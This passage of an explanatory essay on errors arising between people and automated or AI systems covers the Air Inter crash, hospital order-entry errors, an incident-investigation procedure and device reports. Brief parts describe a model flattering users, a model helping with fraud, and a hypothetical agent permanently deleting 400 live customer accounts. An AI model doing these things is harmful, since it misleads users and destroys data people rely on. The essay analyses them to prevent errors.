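# Errors that arise from the interaction between people and AI systems

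## What counts as an interaction error

When work done with an AI system goes wrong, the cause may be a bad output from the model or a mistake by the person using it. In an interaction error, the model is capable and the person competent, but the way they work together causes harm. A fact may never pass from one to the other, the person may accept advice they had no practical way to check, or the workflow may give nobody a chance to look at the result before it takes effect. Engineers and accident investigators encountered these errors in older kinds of automation long before large language models (AI models trained to produce text, such as those behind chatbots), and one of the best documented cases involves an autopilot.

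### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg with 96 people on board when it hit a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile, about 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway. Eighty-seven people died. The approach required a descent of about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet per minute.

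The A320's autopilot gave pilots two ways to command a descent. In flight path angle mode they chose an angle in degrees, and in vertical speed mode they chose a rate in feet per minute. The same knob set the value in both modes, and the same window displayed it, always as two digits. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the crash by the US aviation regulator, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". Apart from the decimal point, the only difference in the window was a mode label in letters a third the size of the digits. The button that switched modes was in the middle of the panel, some way from the knob. An identical button right beside the knob displayed the altitude in metres. About four minutes before the descent, the captain had gone through the approach aloud and correctly converted the chart's 5.5% slope into 3.3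 degrees.

The reason the aircraft then descended so fast is uncertain. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) rates two explanations as "quite probable". In one, the pilots forgot to change modes or pressed the wrong button, and dialled 3.3 degrees believing they were in flight path angle mode. In the other, they knew they were in vertical speed mode, and the captain mechanically dialled 33 because that was the figure from the briefing. The investigating commission thought a malfunction of the control panel unlikely but could not exclude it. Eight months after the crash, a panel on another A320 passed corrupted values to its autopilot.

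Even the mode had to be inferred, because the surviving data recorder did not store it and nothing the pilots said revealed it. The commission therefore simulated the descent. The autopilot begins to ease off as the aircraft nears the commanded value, at a point that depends on the mode. In the simulations, this happened at about 1,965 feet per minute in flight path angle mode, even with the steepest angle the pilots could select, and at about 2,250 in vertical speed mode. The recording showed the change at roughly 2,250, so the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. The simulations could not show what the pilots believed.

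The pilots also skipped many of the required call-outs and the required comparison of their height with their distance from the airport. These checks would probably have saved them. Both pilots were new to the aircraft, with 162 and 61 hours on it. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain extended the airbrakes, evidently because the aircraft was speeding up, but gave no sign of noticing the descent rate, which the same screen displayed in amber. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system.

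The commission could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the panel's layout and the accident. But it judged that pilots were quite likely to confuse 33 with 3.3 and very unlikely to notice the confusion from the window alone. It also had evidence that other crews made mode errors of this kind fairly often in training, and reported incidents suggested that in service these errors went undetected for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. The commission recommended an unambiguous display because it expected that something would sooner or later weaken a crew's cross-checking again, whatever their level of training. The later version of the panel shows a rate of 3,300 as "-3300".

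### How an accident can happen when every part works

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of accidents that no single breakdown explains. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly changes others, which leaves little time to step in.

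Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but reject his fatalism. They point out that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its connections. In a footnote that matters more here, they add that Perrow's accidents begin with failures, usually several small ones that combine, but parts that have not failed can also interact in unsafe ways.

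Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) analyses one such case, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst inside. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose above its limit, and an automatic protection system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This also trapped the gas. The operators, who had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor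 exploded, even though the valves and the protection system had worked as designed.

A part can work as designed even if the design is bad. It fails only if it doesn't meet a requirement that people stated or assumed. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because no one had designed them to stop a car in that distance.

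Leveson goes further and argues that software does not fail unless the hardware does. In her view, software does exactly what its developers intended, and any problem lies in those intentions. This applies only partly to language models. Developers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and the trained model can give false answers that they did not intend. It therefore makes sense to speak of a fault in a model, provided that one can name the expectation it did not meet.

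### The definitions and the test

A *component fault* occurs when either the model or a person fails to do what was specified or reasonably expected. An *interaction error* is a harmful or wrong outcome that the same people, using the same model, would have avoided with a different interface, workflow or division of labour. The *configuration* is everything that may vary in the second definition: the interface, the model's instructions and permissions, the points at which a human must approve something, and the division of tasks. Permissions and approvals matter most with an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions toward a user's goal over several steps. Health informatics has an older and broader term, *technology-induced error*, for errors that arise from a technology or from its use in real clinical work.

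To classify an outcome, an investigator asks three questions, each time changing one thing and leaving the rest as it was.

1. Would another model have prevented the outcome?
2. Would another competent person have prevented it?
3. Would another configuration have prevented it?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the outcome is an interaction error. A yes to the first or second question does not by itself establish a component fault, because the replacement may be better than could reasonably be expected. To establish a fault, the investigator also has to show that the actual model or person fell below the specification or reasonable expectations.

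The alternatives must be realistic. Having ten experts review every output, or not using the model at all, would have prevented almost any error. The question is useful only for arrangements that someone could have put in place at the time and that would still have got the work done. The other model should also be one that existed or that a developer could have built. "Prevented" often has to mean "made much less likely", since nobody can rerun the event.

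If an outcome required a weak model, an inattentive user and a poor display all at once, changing any one of them would have averted it. In other cases, only changing more than one of them together would have worked. For example, a warning beside doubtful answers helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful, so the investigator has to test changes to the model and display together.

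The test gives a mixed result for the Air Inter crash, with the autopilot in the place of the model. An autopilot that blocked so steep a descent so close to the ground would have prevented the crash, but the one on board was not required to do this and, unless the panel malfunctioned, had no fault. A crew that made the required height checks would probably have noticed the descent in time, so omitting them was a component fault on the human side. A window reading "-3300" would probably also have prevented the crash, because on either of the two likelier explanations the pilots would have seen a number that did not match the one they had in mind. It would not have helped if the value was corrupted after they set it. The crash was therefore probably an interaction error, with a component fault alongside it, but the reconstruction is too uncertain to be sure.

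None of these answers settles who is to blame. Flight International reported that a court acquitted Bernard Ziegler, chief engineer at Airbus at the time, of charges relating to the aircraft's design, although by then the autopilot interface had changed. The acquittal and the change are consistent, because a different display could have saved the aircraft even if its absence was not a crime, or even negligence.

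Recording every yes is useful because people tend to fix only what investigators have named as a cause. *Engineering a Safer World* describes how earlier incidents with the Airbus A300 led to a modification of its flight control computers. Nobody had formally listed the computers as a cause, so the modification was recommended rather than mandatory. China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair. In April 1994, one of its A300s crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people.

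### Four hard cases

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a drug. The chatbot confidently gives twice the true figure, and the nurse uses it. If another model would have given the right figure, and the hospital supplied the chatbot for questions of this sort, the wrong figure is a component fault. Whether the nurse was also at fault depends on what checking was possible and customary. If the official dosing table was one click away and ward rules required checking it, another competent nurse would have caught the error. If there was no table and no rule, most competent nurses would have done the same. People are known to show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, without enough checking. A screen that showed the dosing table's entry beside the chatbot's answer would very likely have exposed the discrepancy. The case is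 therefore both a model fault and an interaction error, and an investigator who blames only the model will miss the easier repair. The closest parallel in the Air Inter inquiry is the corrupted value. The commission thought this would have been the hardest of the possible explanations for a crew to detect, because the pilots would have made the right selections and still met an abnormal response.

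In the second case, a patient describes a headache to a medical chatbot and leaves out a stiff neck, not knowing that it matters. The chatbot never asks, and gives advice that would be sound for a headache alone. Neither has said anything false. It would be odd to call the patient incompetent, since knowing which symptoms matter is the expertise the patient came for. Another model might have asked, but whether the failure to ask is a fault depends on the specification, as with the brakes. It is a fault in a model offered to the public as a first point of medical advice, because taking a history is part of that job, but not in a model built to answer medical questions that already contain all the relevant facts. The third answer is yes either way, because a short list of warning signs to tick before the conversation would have brought out the stiff neck with the same patient and the same model.

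The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after a similar silence, killing 193 people. *Engineering a Safer World* recounts that the captain could not see the bow doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them, so he could only assume that someone had closed them. The crewman responsible was asleep in his cabin. People can be harmed without anyone saying anything false when a procedure treats the absence of a report as good news.

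Flattery is harder to classify. Some models tend to agree with users or to praise their work more than it deserves. This tendency appears only when there is a user with an opinion to agree with, so a test made up of neutral questions will miss it. It can still be a fault in the model, just as worn brakes are a fault in the car even though the wear shows only when somebody brakes. It is a model fault if it persists when users and interfaces change. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, offer a method that helps here, although they designed it for systems such as air traffic control. They map every point at which information passes between person and machine and ask a set of standard questions about each, including how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. To check for flattery, a tester submits the same essay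 twice, once with a note that the user is proud of it and once with a note that the user thinks it poor. If the model's assessment changes to match the note, the model has a component fault, because people may reasonably expect it to assess the essay itself. The flattery may also be an interaction error, since a form that passed on the essay without the user's opinion would prevent some of the harm without any change to the model.

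The remaining case is deliberate misuse. The word "misuse" can be confusing because it doesn't always imply harmful intent. Larwood and colleagues sort what users do into use, misuse, abuse and disuse, according to whether people use the output as the designer intended. In their example, an air traffic controller receives a recommended landing order too complicated to understand in the time available. Ignoring it is disuse, and following it without understanding it is misuse. The controller means no harm in either case, unlike someone who asks a model for help with a fraud and gets it.

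In the fraud case the second question does not help, because the user may be entirely competent and an honest user would not have made the request. The first question still applies, because if the developer specified that the model should refuse such requests, compliance was a component fault. If an identity check or narrower permissions would have stopped the fraud, the outcome meets the definition of an interaction error. Leveson's method of hazard analysis likewise treats intended and unintended losses alike, since in both the aim is to find how the loss can happen and prevent it. Recording the two separately is still useful, because a fraudster will try to get round a new safeguard and a person who made a mistake usually will not. Evidence that a design protects cooperative users is therefore weak evidence that it stops hostile ones.

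### Would a better model make the category empty?

One could object that a good enough model would have prevented the error in all four cases. It would have asked about the stiff neck, given the correct dose or said that it could not, judged the essay on its merits, and detected the fraud. A similarly good autopilot would have asked the Air Inter crew to confirm a descent at 3,300 feet per minute, at night, toward high ground. If a good enough model can make up for anything its user does or leaves out, then every so-called interaction error is a fault in the model, and discussing interfaces and workflows only distracts from that fault.

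The objection treats a possible remedy as though it were the cause. If a faulty heater starts a fire that a sprinkler would have put out, the cause is still the heater. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that accident investigators sometimes work backwards and pick as the "root cause" the first event they feel able to do something about, which can badly distort the account. After American fighters shot down a US Army helicopter over Iraq in 1994, the official chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the required radio frequency, but left out that their commander had exempted helicopters from that requirement. Similarly, people who build models will tend to trace every accident back to the model, because that is the part they can improve.

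The same argument can also make every interaction error the person's fault. A good enough user would look up every dose, mention every symptom and discount every compliment, and a good enough crew would have read the small letters in the window. Manufacturers have used this version in their own defense. When a cargo door on an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, in 1972, McDonnell Douglas blamed the incident entirely on the baggage handler who had closed it, although federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers were asking for design changes. Because the argument works equally well against the model and the user, it gives no reason to blame one rather than the other.

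No model can make up for every gap in the system around it. It cannot use a test result that the hospital's software never passes to it, restore a warning that the interface cuts off, or add a second reader to a workflow that has none. A better model may work around some of these gaps, for instance by asking for the missing result, but only if the system is set up so that it has someone to ask.

Even so, the objection is right about several things. Reasonable expectations rise as models become more capable, so the way an error is classified can change over time. Once most medical chatbots ask about warning signs, one that doesn't is faulty by the ordinary standard, and an outcome that an investigator would once have classed only as an interaction error now also involves a component fault. The objection is often right about remedies too. A developer who trains a model to ask follow-up questions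 improves every product that uses it, whereas each hospital has to redesign its own intake form. A company that makes both the model and the interface can choose either repair, so the boundary between them matters less.

It also guards against misuse of the term. A developer facing a complaint can nearly always claim that some interface would have prevented the harm, and the claim will often be true. But a yes to the third question does not answer the first, which the investigator still has to ask.

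## Reconstructing a single incident with methods from hospital computing

Investigators have to establish what the system did, what the person saw and what the person believed before they can ask whether another model, person or configuration would have prevented an outcome. The Air Inter commission never learned what the pilots believed. This work has been easier in hospital computing, because the software keeps logs and researchers can usually interview the doctors and nurses afterwards. Researchers there developed their methods in the early 2000s, when software that hospitals had bought to prevent medication errors turned out to cause some.

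### How order entry produced new errors

With computerized physician order entry (CPOE), a doctor orders drugs and tests on a screen instead of on a paper chart. The order reaches the pharmacy at once, nobody has to decipher handwriting, and the software can warn of some dangerous doses and combinations. A clinical pharmacist found errors in 3.4% of computerized prescriptions and 27.0% of paper ones in the intensive care units compared in *Impact of computerized physician order entry on medication prescription errors*.

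*Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) provides the best-known evidence of new errors. Koppel, a sociologist, began by asking 14 junior doctors at a 750-bed American teaching hospital about stress and other sources of prescribing error. The doctors brought up the software, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers then held five focus groups, interviewed pharmacists, nurses, senior doctors and managers, and followed staff at work. Finally, they surveyed 261 junior doctors, about 90% of those who regularly ordered drugs through the system.

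They identified 22 ways in which the system made medication errors more likely. Ten arose because information was scattered across screens and across computer systems that did not exchange it. For example, the order screen listed drugs in the units that the pharmacy stocked. The pharmacy might stock 10 mg units of a drug whose usual dose was 20 or 30 mg, and some doctors took 10 mg to be the usual or smallest effective dose. The other twelve arose because the software's rules did not fit the way the hospital worked. A surgical team might want a drug "tomorrow" at 7 a.m., but if the intern entered the order after midnight, "tomorrow" meant a day later and the patient went 24 hours without it.

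The survey covered only some of the 22 risks. The table gives the share of junior doctors who reported each problem over the previous three months.

| Problem reported to Koppel and colleagues | At least once | A few times a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| Used the display to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug | 73% | 38% |
| Used the display to find the dose range of an unfamiliar drug | 82% | 41% |
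| Cancelled a drug hours late because of scattered displays | 51% | 22% |
| Saw a gap in antibiotic treatment because reapproval came late | 83% | 40% |
| Could not quickly tell which patient an order was for | 55% | 23% |
| Was unsure of a patient's drugs because of multiple displays | 72% | 46% |
| Ordered late because the system was down | 84% | 47% |
| Had trouble specifying a drug or ordering an unlisted one | 92% | 55% |

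The article's abstract gives higher frequencies. It states that three quarters of the doctors observed each risk and that the risks therefore occurred weekly or more often. But the first column averages about 74% and the second only about 39%, so the "three quarters" seems to describe doctors who had encountered a problem at all. Borycki (2013) repeats the higher frequency in *Technology-Induced Errors*, citing the study as showing that 75% of the doctors saw such an error at least once a week.

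Critics also pointed out that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the researchers had studied it at a single hospital, which no longer used it, according to American Medical News (2005). By contrast, the director of AHRQ, the US agency that funded the study, called the findings typical of products early in their implementation (AHRQ, 2005), although this hospital had been running the system since 1997. Koppel and colleagues conceded that they had studied only one site but noted that the product had held as much as 60% of the market. More seriously, the survey measured risky situations rather than injuries to patients, and the study did not compare the system with paper. Its findings are therefore compatible with the intensive care result, since a system can remove many errors and still add a few that nobody is looking for.

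It is harder to establish whether the added errors kill people. Borycki cites a study by Han and colleagues in which deaths at a children's acute care unit rose from 2.80% of patients (39 of 1,394) before order entry to 6.57% (36 of 548) after it. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes in the same period, and the totals do not show how any one child died.

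Ash, Berg and Coiera (2004), in *Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care*, had already sorted such errors by the activity in which they arise. Some occur when people enter or retrieve information, as when a doctor mistakes a list of stocked units for a list of doses. Others occur in communication and coordination. At Koppel's hospital, reminders to renew an antibiotic were stickers on the paper chart, while the doctors ordered drugs from the electronic one. The stickers were correct and the electronic chart worked, but the doctors who needed the reminders had stopped looking at the paper chart. An investigator can often find an error in entering or retrieving information in the log of a single session, but an error in communication or coordination may leave no trace in any one log.

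### Technology-induced errors and why testing misses them

Elizabeth Borycki and Andre Kushniruk, health informatics researchers at the University of Victoria in Canada, have done much of the work on what they call technology-induced errors. In *Theories, Models and Frameworks for Diagnosing Technology-Induced Error*, Borycki, Kushniruk and Brender (2010) define these as errors that may arise from the design and development of a technology, from how an organisation installs and customises it, or from the interaction between the technology and the new ways of working it brings.

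The list of stocked units is a design error. Installation can go wrong when a hospital poorly coordinates separate versions of the software for testing, training and live use. Borycki mentions this problem among the findings of Campbell and colleagues, who studied health software after its release. A doctor might, for example, enter a real order in the training version, where nobody would act on it. The antibiotic stickers belong to the third origin, because they became useless only when doctors changed where they worked.

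The definition of technology-induced error covers more than interaction errors. If a programming mistake doubles every dose, the result is a technology-induced error and a component fault. It is also an interaction error only if a realistic change to the screens or workflow would have caught the doubled dose.

One term easily confused with this one is *unintended consequence*, which means any result of a technology that nobody set out to produce, whether or not it involves a mistake. Campbell and colleagues found nine kinds, only one of which was new kinds of error. The others included extra work for clinicians, negative emotions and shifts in power. Ash and other colleagues added in 2007 that "unintended" does not mean "unanticipated". For example, a hospital may expect its doctors to spend longer typing without wanting them to.

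An *e-iatrogenic event* is patient harm caused at least partly by health software. The term adapts "iatrogenic", which describes harm caused by medical treatment. *Electronic health records* gives the example of a patient whose cancer treatment began several years late because the system directed the doctor to an old, normal examination instead of the latest one. The software was running normally. If a confusing screen leads to a wrong order and a pharmacist catches it, that is a technology-induced error but not an e-iatrogenic event, so investigators who wait for harm will miss it.

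Ordinary software testing tends to miss technology-induced errors. In black-box testing, testers supply inputs and compare the outputs with a specification. In white-box testing, they also use their knowledge of the code to test its internal paths. The list of stocked units would pass both kinds of test because it correctly displayed what the pharmacy had on its shelves. The error arose when a doctor in a hurry drew a conclusion from the list.

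The specification can be wrong too. Borycki and colleagues point out that people do not always work the way they think they do, that different people do the same job differently, and that staff sometimes break the rules. A vendor may also design its product around one model hospital and build in that hospital's bad practices. Tests written from the same specification will have the same gaps. Staff may not notice the resulting errors either, and so never report them.

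To trace an error back through these stages, Borycki and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychologist James Reason. The nurse or doctor who makes the visible mistake is at the "sharp end". The hospital that customised the software, the vendor that wrote it, the model hospital and the regulators are toward the "blunt end". Each can introduce a weakness, and an accident becomes possible when the weaknesses line up. This theory is still undeveloped. Borycki and colleagues searched the medical literature up to the end of 2009, and only six of 191 results described a relevant framework, model or theory. They call for research into whether such models can predict errors. The scheme has a more modest use for investigators, as a list of places to look after they find who made the visible mistake.

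### The potassium overdose

*Comprehensive Analysis of a Medication Dosing Error Related to CPOE* (Horský, Kuperman and Patel, 2005) reconstructs the case of an elderly patient with kidney failure and other illnesses who was receiving potassium chloride for a potassium deficiency. According to Healthcare IT News' *IT no cure-all for prescription errors*, the patient received more than three times the maximum allowable dose intravenously over about two days. Potassium helps regulate the heartbeat, and too much can stop the heart. Failing kidneys make an overdose more dangerous because they clear potassium slowly.

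The researchers used the order-entry system's usage logs to build a chronology of events and work out how each depended on earlier ones. They held semi-structured interviews with the clinicians involved, asking prepared questions and following up on the answers. They also carried out a usability inspection, in which specialists check the screens for features likely to mislead a user. They then compared all the evidence to see how the error had developed and spread.

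Each source provides something the others lack. A log can show that a doctor opened a results page and ordered more potassium soon afterwards, but not which result the doctor thought was the latest. The doctor can say which, but memory is unreliable and people tend to describe their reasoning as neater than it was. Inspecting the page can show that it made an old result easy to mistake for a new one, which makes the doctor's account more credible but does not prove that anyone made that mistake that day.

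Horský and colleagues found four kinds of contributing condition:

- Laboratory results were confusing to review on screen. Doctors adjust potassium to the patient's latest blood level, so this affected the information on which the orders rested.
- The ordering system was hard to use.
- Users had not had adequate training.
- The system's safeguards were weak. Healthcare IT News mentions a lack of warnings.

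None of these is a broken part. The paper attributes the error to faults in the interaction between people and systems, and concludes that a method confined to one specialty would not have found them. A programmer checking the code, a trainer reviewing the staff and a designer criticising the screens would each have seen only part of the problem.

The overdose was very probably an interaction error by the test in the previous section, with the order-entry software treated as the model. Clearer results and a warning about the accumulated dose were realistic changes, and either could well have prevented it. The case for a component fault on the human side is weakened by the hospital's failure to train its staff properly, since they may still have met the standard it could reasonably expect of them.

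The recommendations followed from the findings and covered the layout and functions of the screens, new alerts, changes to training, and the steps in potassium ordering where mistakes were likely. Horský told Healthcare IT News that the hospital had adopted all of them. That was good for its patients, but because the hospital made every change together, there is no way to tell which condition had mattered most. Another hospital's experience suggests how much revising the screens alone can do. It recorded 77 potassium chloride dosing errors in one study period after introducing order entry, 101 in the next, and none after it revised its potassium ordering screens.

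Routine incident reports seldom contain enough information to support this kind of analysis. In *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, reviewers could assign a cause from the reports to only 403 of the errors related to order entry, or 31%.

### A procedure for AI incidents

Writing about medical AI already uses the idea of technology-induced error. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* treats health technology both as a way to prevent errors and as a source of new ones. Horský's method needs some additions for incidents involving a language model, because the model may answer the same question differently the next time, and its provider may update or withdraw it within months. The text the model receives also usually includes much that the user never typed or saw, such as the developer's instructions and documents that the software looked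 up.

An investigator should therefore save the following before anyone repairs the system.

| Evidence | What to save | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Everything the model received: the user's words, the developer's instructions, retrieved documents, earlier conversation, and a note of anything the software cut to save space | Whether a missing fact ever reached the model |
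| Outputs | The full text, every action the model took and its result, the exact model version and its settings | Whether the answer was wrong given what the model had |
| Screen state | A recording or screenshots at the size the person used, including warnings and whatever they had to scroll to see | Whether the person could have noticed the problem |
| Permissions | What the model could do without asking, the wording of each approval request, and recent changes to either | Whether anyone had a real chance to stop the action |
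| Time pressure | Workload, deadlines, interruptions, and the seconds between each request and its approval | Whether checking was practicable |
| Handovers | Notes and summaries that passed between shifts, between sessions or from one AI agent to another | Where information dropped out |

The work can then go in this order.

1. *Build one timeline.* For each moment, set down what the model received, what it produced, what the person could see and what the person did. Where the evidence is missing, leave a visible gap instead of filling it with the likeliest guess.
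2. *Interview the people involved.* Do this early, one person at a time, and before showing anyone the logs. Ask what they thought was happening at each point and what they expected next.
3. *Have an outsider inspect the screens.* This should be someone who understands interface design, had no part in the incident, and can see the same data that the user saw.
4. *Compare the accounts.* A point where the log and the interview disagree often marks the place where a person's picture of the system departed from what the system was doing.
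5. *Rerun the incident with changes.* Try another model, then other competent users, then another configuration, and then combinations. Because outputs vary, run each version many times and compare how often the error occurs.

An investigator can also ask the model why it acted as it did, but should not treat the answer as an interview. The model generates new text in response, which may be a plausible but false explanation. The answer can suggest something to test in the fifth step.

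Suppose an AI agent removing duplicates from a company's customer database permanently deletes 400 accounts that customers still use. The log shows that the agent asked for approval and that a clerk gave it six seconds later. Someone who read only the log would blame the clerk for carelessness or the agent for bad judgement.

The rest of the evidence changes the explanation of the incident. The approval window gave the number of records and displayed the first five, which really were duplicates. The clerk says in the interview that deleted records could always be restored for 30 days. That was true until the previous week, when an administrator gave the agent permission to delete permanently. In an earlier session, a colleague had told the agent that accounts marked "merged" were still in use, but the software did not carry that instruction over to the new session.

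The investigator can now test whether the agent leaves the merged accounts alone when the instruction is restored, and whether other clerks refuse approval when the window displays a sample of the merged records. Making deletions reversible needs no experiment, since it would have prevented the permanent loss whatever the clerk believed. That is enough to make the loss an interaction error. Whether the agent was also at fault depends on the information available to it. If the database's documentation explained the "merged" label and the agent had access to it, a competent agent should have checked. If the only explanation was in the lost instruction, it is much harder to name an expectation that the agent failed to meet.

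### Finding these errors before release

Simulated use can provide much the same evidence. Borycki describes a study she published with Kushniruk and others in 2005, in which doctors tried out prescribing software for a handheld device before its release. The researchers gave them typical prescribing tasks and asked them to comment aloud on the interface as they worked. Prescription errors were associated with particular features of the interface, such as the small display and hard-to-see information. An error was highly likely where there was a serious usability problem.

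The method works because it tests the software while a person is using it. Checking whether the device stores "10 mg" correctly doesn't show how often a doctor picks 10 mg by mistake. Watching the doctor also lets an observer connect the wrong prescription to the feature that led to it, which is difficult to do months later from an incident report.

A simulation with one doctor and one device in a quiet room will expose only some of the errors. Borycki and colleagues use a framework by Ken Eason that separates three levels of interaction. The first is between the user and the interface, where an unclear screen can cause a wrong entry. The second is the use of the system to complete a task, where an interruption may come halfway through an order. The third is social and organisational, where the system may disrupt communication among staff. A simulation needs interruptions, colleagues and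 a handover to expose errors at the second and third levels. The antibiotic stickers, for example, would have caused no trouble in a test with one doctor and no paper chart.

*A Methodology for Validating Safety Heuristics Using Clinical Simulations* extends the approach to checking the rules of thumb that designers use to make health software safe. In tests of an AI system, participants should write their own prompts, because testers who supply complete, well-worded questions will never see a patient leave out a symptom such as a stiff neck.

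Even a good simulation covers only a sample of real use, so a hospital that has simulated a system still needs to investigate what happens on its wards. Borycki and colleagues observe that each method finds certain types of error at certain stages, although studies before and after installation have found some of the same errors.

### Where reconstructions go wrong

Hindsight distorts an investigation from the start. Once people know that a patient received three times the maximum dose, the order that led to it looks obviously wrong. At the time, it was one of dozens, on a screen that had shown similar figures many times without harm. The investigator also reads the log as a connected sequence with the irrelevant events already removed, whereas the doctor encountered the relevant events one at a time, mixed in with the rest.

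One remedy is to show the screens, in their original order and with the distractions left in, to other competent people who do not know the outcome. If most of them make the same choice, the original user was probably not careless. Another remedy is to check how often the same warning or odd figure appeared on days when nothing went wrong. If a warning is false 99 times in 100, the fact that a user dismissed it is poor evidence that they ignored something obvious.

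Investigators also tend to stop when they reach a human mistake. In a case on PSNet, a patient-safety site, a hospital computer automatically set an antibiotic dose for the next logical time, which would have delayed it by four hours. A pharmacist saw the danger and tried to override the setting. The computer then changed the start date from Tuesday to Wednesday, and the delay became 25 hours. "The pharmacist entered the wrong date" would be a nearly accurate incident report, but the pharmacist was the only person who had noticed the first problem. More careful checking might have caught the new date, as the commentary on the case acknowledges. An alert might also have caught it, since there are few good reasons to order an antibiotic more than 24 hours ahead.

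Koppel and colleagues think that habits like this helped hide order-entry errors. Clinicians worked around problems instead of reporting them, and people blamed the problems on poor training or on staff not following the rules. They urge hospitals to pursue the "second story" behind an error. The first story is that a doctor ordered too little of a drug. The second is that the doctor read the dose from a screen that listed what the pharmacy had in stock, as most of the doctor's colleagues did. The second story need not excuse the doctor, since it could instead show that the doctor saw the correct dose and ignored it.

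Searching for a single root cause does a different kind of damage, by leaving other causes unaddressed. In the potassium case, an investigator who blamed inadequate training would have arranged a course and left the confusing results page in place for the next tired doctor. One who blamed the page might have redesigned it but never added a warning.

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake of listing every imperfection they find. Any hospital has awkward screens and overworked staff on days when nobody is hurt, so the presence of a condition does not prove that it contributed. For each condition, the investigator should be able to say when in the timeline it changed what somebody saw, believed or did, and whether removing it would have made the error less likely. A condition that fails both tests may still need fixing, but it does not belong in the explanation of the incident.

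## Counting interaction errors in incident reports and chat logs

A reconstruction explains one incident, but deciding which safeguards to pay for also requires knowing which kinds of error recur. Researchers find this out by coding, which means reading many records, assigning each to one or more categories under written rules, and counting the records in each category. The counts depend on how the records were created. An incident report exists only if someone noticed a problem, thought it worth reporting and described it. A chat log doesn't depend on a complaint, but what the user typed may not show what they wanted or did next.

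### Who reports, and what they report

The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a public database of safety reports on medical devices, called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must file a report when a moderate- or high-risk device may have contributed to a death or injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. Between January 2015 and October 2021, the database received 266 reports on 25 devices that used machine learning, according to their makers or approval documents.

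Two investigators classified each report as either a device problem or a use problem, meaning a problem in how somebody used the device. They based this on the root cause the reporter named or the most important factor leading up to the event.

| | Patient harmed | Patient not harmed | Total | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use problems | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
| Device problems | 33 | 215 | 248 | 13% |

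The relative risk is the ratio of the two shares, (10 ÷ 18) ÷ (33 ÷ 248), or about 4.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 7. Use problems made up only 7% of the reports, but those reports were about four times as likely as the others to involve harm.

The reporting rules may explain why use problems appear more dangerous than device problems. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody is hurt. But when a nurse enters a wrong setting and corrects it in time, the device has not malfunctioned, and probably nobody files a report. The database therefore probably lacks many harmless use problems but includes many harmless device problems. Nobody knows how many reports are missing, but 57 more reports of harmless use problems would remove the difference, because 10 harmful cases out of 75 is also 13%.

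A single model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. Typical complaints were that its arm moved without a command or that a scan stopped halfway, which could happen on a machine without machine learning. The finding that 93% of reports concerned device problems therefore largely reflects problems with one product's moving parts. Among the other 82 reports, use problems could make up as much as 22%. This machine affects the relative risk less, because 26 of its reports (14%) involved harm, close to the rate for device problems generally.

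Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, and they have an interest in whether a problem is attributed to the user. Five reports concern people who used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor detects irregular rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks, as its labelling stated. The manufacturer attributed all five cases to use error. At least one of these people delayed seeking emergency care because of the result.

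By the three-question test, the monitor had no fault in that case, since it did what its maker had specified. It would also be harsh to call someone incompetent for reading "normal" as good news during a heart attack. A note on the result screen that the monitor cannot rule out a heart attack would have been easy to add, and might well have sent that person to hospital sooner. This looks like an interaction error with no component fault on either side, although it is classed as a use problem in the reports. In another use problem, someone planning radiotherapy at home, apparently on a small laptop screen, moved the treatment target with an accidental click, and the later review did not catch it. That was a human slip, perhaps followed by a poor review, but a request to confirm the move could also have prevented the error. Because "use problem" covers both cases, the 18 reports are not a count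 of either human faults or interaction errors.

The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that the reports are not intended for estimating how often adverse events occur, tracking changes in that rate or comparing devices. Its *Device Adverse Event Overview* explains that events may go unreported and that the agency lacks information on how often people use each device. The number of reports cannot by itself establish that a problem exists, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*.

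### What recalls add

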